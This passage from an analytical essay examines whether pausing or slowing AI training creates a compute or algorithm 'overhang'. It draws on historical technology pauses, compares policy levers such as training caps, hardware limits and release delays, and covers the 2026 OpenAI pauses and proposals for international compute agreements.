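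felipecalerof describes a "critical window", the range of capabilities in which preparation achieves most because the dangerous systems are close enough to study but not yet here. The same two-year ban can then have very different results. The table measures capability by the size of the largest training run, compared with the last run before the ban, and considers an early and a late window:

| What happens | Time spent between 5 and 25 times | Time spent between 125 and 625 times |
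|---|---|---|
| No ban | 12 months, from year 1 | 12 months, from year 3 |
| Run doubles when the ban ends, then grows fivefold a year | 12 months, from year 2.6 | 12 months, from year 4.6 |
| Run doubles when the ban ends, then grows tenfold a year | 8 months, from year 2.4 | 8 months, from year 3.8 |
| Full catch-up on the day the ban ends | None | 12 months, from year 3 |

If AI progress catches up instantly after a ban, the result is disastrous when the critical window lies inside the jump. If the window lies beyond the jump, the ban changes neither when people enter the window nor how long they spend in it. felipecalerof similarly argues that when a short pause ends well before the window, the overhang has time to run out and the pause has almost no effect on the window.

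The tenfold row is the hardest to judge. The ban takes away 3.6 of the late window's twelve months but gives people nine and a half more months to prepare before it. The ban does harm only if a month inside the window is worth more than about 2.6 months before it. People who think safety research needs the most capable models will say a month inside is worth more than that. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the research has to be done in sequence, have more reason to value the early months.

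The effect of an overhang also depends on how fast developers catch up. Many people who worry about overhangs also expect the last stretch before superintelligence to take only a year or two. A hardware overhang could shorten that period substantially only if developers used it up within months. A large training run alone takes several months, so this is plausible only if the data centres are already built.

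### Pauses in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while one of their main inputs kept improving. To count as a precedent, a technology also had to progress unusually fast after the pause until it returned to its old trend. He went through several hundred graphs, including those from a database of 135 technologies and from AI Impacts' study of discontinuities.

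The land speed record came closest to a leap after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again just short of the pre-war trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds that the rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year. Yet it finds no jump worth more than ten years of progress when it compares the new records with a single trend through all the earlier ones. Few people had much money at stake, and if fast cars had been valuable, somebody would probably have fitted a jet engine sooner.

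Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by rapid growth, but Heninger excluded them because technical problems had caused the slow periods. One generation of cables, for example, needed three improvements at the same time. These cases are poor evidence about bans, though they do show that a technology can stall until a missing improvement arrives and then advance quickly. The United States did ban alcohol, from 1920 to 1933. People drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that production costs fell suddenly, but Heninger could not find figures for those costs.

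A reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of the great powers' fleets from 1922 until it lapsed in 1936, as an example of such a leap. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime, and by the reader's count American aircraft-carrier strength then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found a possible catch-up in total naval tonnage for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other powers. He then learned that the data were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The United States would also have built many carriers to fight Japan even without the treaty. The treaty is better evidence that countries evade limits, since Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left.

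Heninger concluded that technologies rarely, if ever, catch up after a pause imposed from outside. He thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the pause ended at all. Temporary bans often turn into lasting rules. For instance, biologists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban a year later with strict guidelines. Bans also drive away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return.

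The search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Hardly any of those several hundred graphs show a technology that governments stopped and then allowed again, so there were few chances to find an overhang. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog also objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

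Heninger had partly anticipated this. Builders of record-breaking cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so jet engines improved without their business, but AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones. The objection is therefore weak against a general ban on AI, which would take away the chip makers' customers, but much stronger against a ban on only the largest training runs, which would leave nearly all those customers in place.

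### Where to put the brake

What builds up during a slowdown depends on which activity the government restricts:

| Restriction | What can still build up | How soon developers could use it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Chips, data and methods that need large runs | Months, if the data centres exist |
| Cap on new chips or data centres | Methods, data and money | Years, because somebody has to build the hardware |
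| Limit on compute for research | Chips that serve customers | Days to reassign the chips, then months of research and training |
| Delay before release | Finished models | Almost at once |

The overhang argument best fits a pause that caps the size of training runs, but that cap gets harder to enforce as the overhang grows. Suppose a forbidden model costs $500 million to train. If computing per dollar doubles every two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same capability will cost $28 million after two years and $1.5 million after four. As felipecalerof notes, more companies and countries could then afford to break the rule, and each would gain more by doing so. More copies of a model could also run at once if the world keeps adding chips while training runs stay the same size. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train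 but needs only about eight to run.

Capping hardware directly limits the computing power that can build up during a pause. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, countries use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Chip factories take time to build, so progress would be slower after a hardware cap was lifted than after a cap on training was lifted. However, a hardware cap also restricts harmless uses. felipecalerof opposes a ban on new data centres because it would hold back scientific systems such as AlphaFold and the spread of weaker, useful AI.

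He would restrict research instead, with a hard limit on the compute a company may use for it, a rising tax below that limit, and a cap on single training runs as a backstop. This should leave fewer new algorithms waiting to be used, although some discoveries take little compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also predicts that if compute grows more slowly, so will the length of tasks that AI can do. A tax has an advantage over a cap, because companies will pay more as AI becomes more valuable, so some of the overhang is used up gradually, though the tax also restrains them less.

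Delaying release does not slow research. Companies keep learning from training, as Stein-Perlman observes, and their private models move further ahead of the public ones. If every model comes out six months late, the public sees the usual rate of progress with a six-month lag. A leap occurs only if companies drop the delay, because customers would then get six months of progress at once.

### The pauses of 2026

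OpenAI provided a small example of a pause in August 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release while it made its research systems more secure. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, which lasted a few weeks according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI risk.

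Three weeks is far too short to test the argument. When the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a three-week delay corresponds to about 10 per cent growth in training compute, and chips become only about 2 per cent cheaper in that time. OpenAI's competitors also kept working. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. If that pause lasts two months, catching up fully with the earlier trend would put OpenAI only about 2 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than resuming from where it stopped. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, and the uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than that 2-point difference.

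On 12 September, between the two pauses, Amodei called on the whole industry to pace its capability gains, and PYMNTS reports that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours. The National describes the aim as slowing improvement enough for safety research and independent evaluation to catch up. A slowdown builds up a smaller overhang than a complete stop of the same length. If the largest run doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, it would be about 6 times below the old trend after two years, compared with 25 times under a complete ban. But the gap would keep growing while the slowdown lasted, reaching almost 100-fold after five years.

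80,000 Hours contrasts safety checkpoints, which halt a company until it can show that its model is under control, with a slowly rising ceiling on training compute. Chips could accumulate while a company was halted and come into use as soon as it passed, whereas a rising ceiling would bring them into use gradually. Better algorithms would still let companies get more from the same compute, so the ceiling would limit progress less than it appears to.

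ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese AI developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It therefore expects that if the United States slowed down by limiting its companies' compute or research methods, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. This matters for the overhang because a government that still felt safely ahead would have less reason to end a slowdown in a panic.

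One proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) would make companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. For an emergency, the paper suggests that companies use all their compute to serve customers. It warns that they might stockpile training data for later and that people would still find ways to run models more efficiently, so the data and algorithmic overhangs could grow even while no large model was in training.

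The group worries most about international agreements. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone, so an American pause could not last much longer than that. A treaty could last for years or decades, and if the treaty collapsed, the unused compute would be "dry tinder". If companies kept building hardware at the present rate of growth, the largest training run would use about a fifth of the compute predicted by the old trend after one year, and about 1/3,000 of it after five. In *AI 2040*, the group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which countries that broke up the agreement would lose the chips they had hoped to use.
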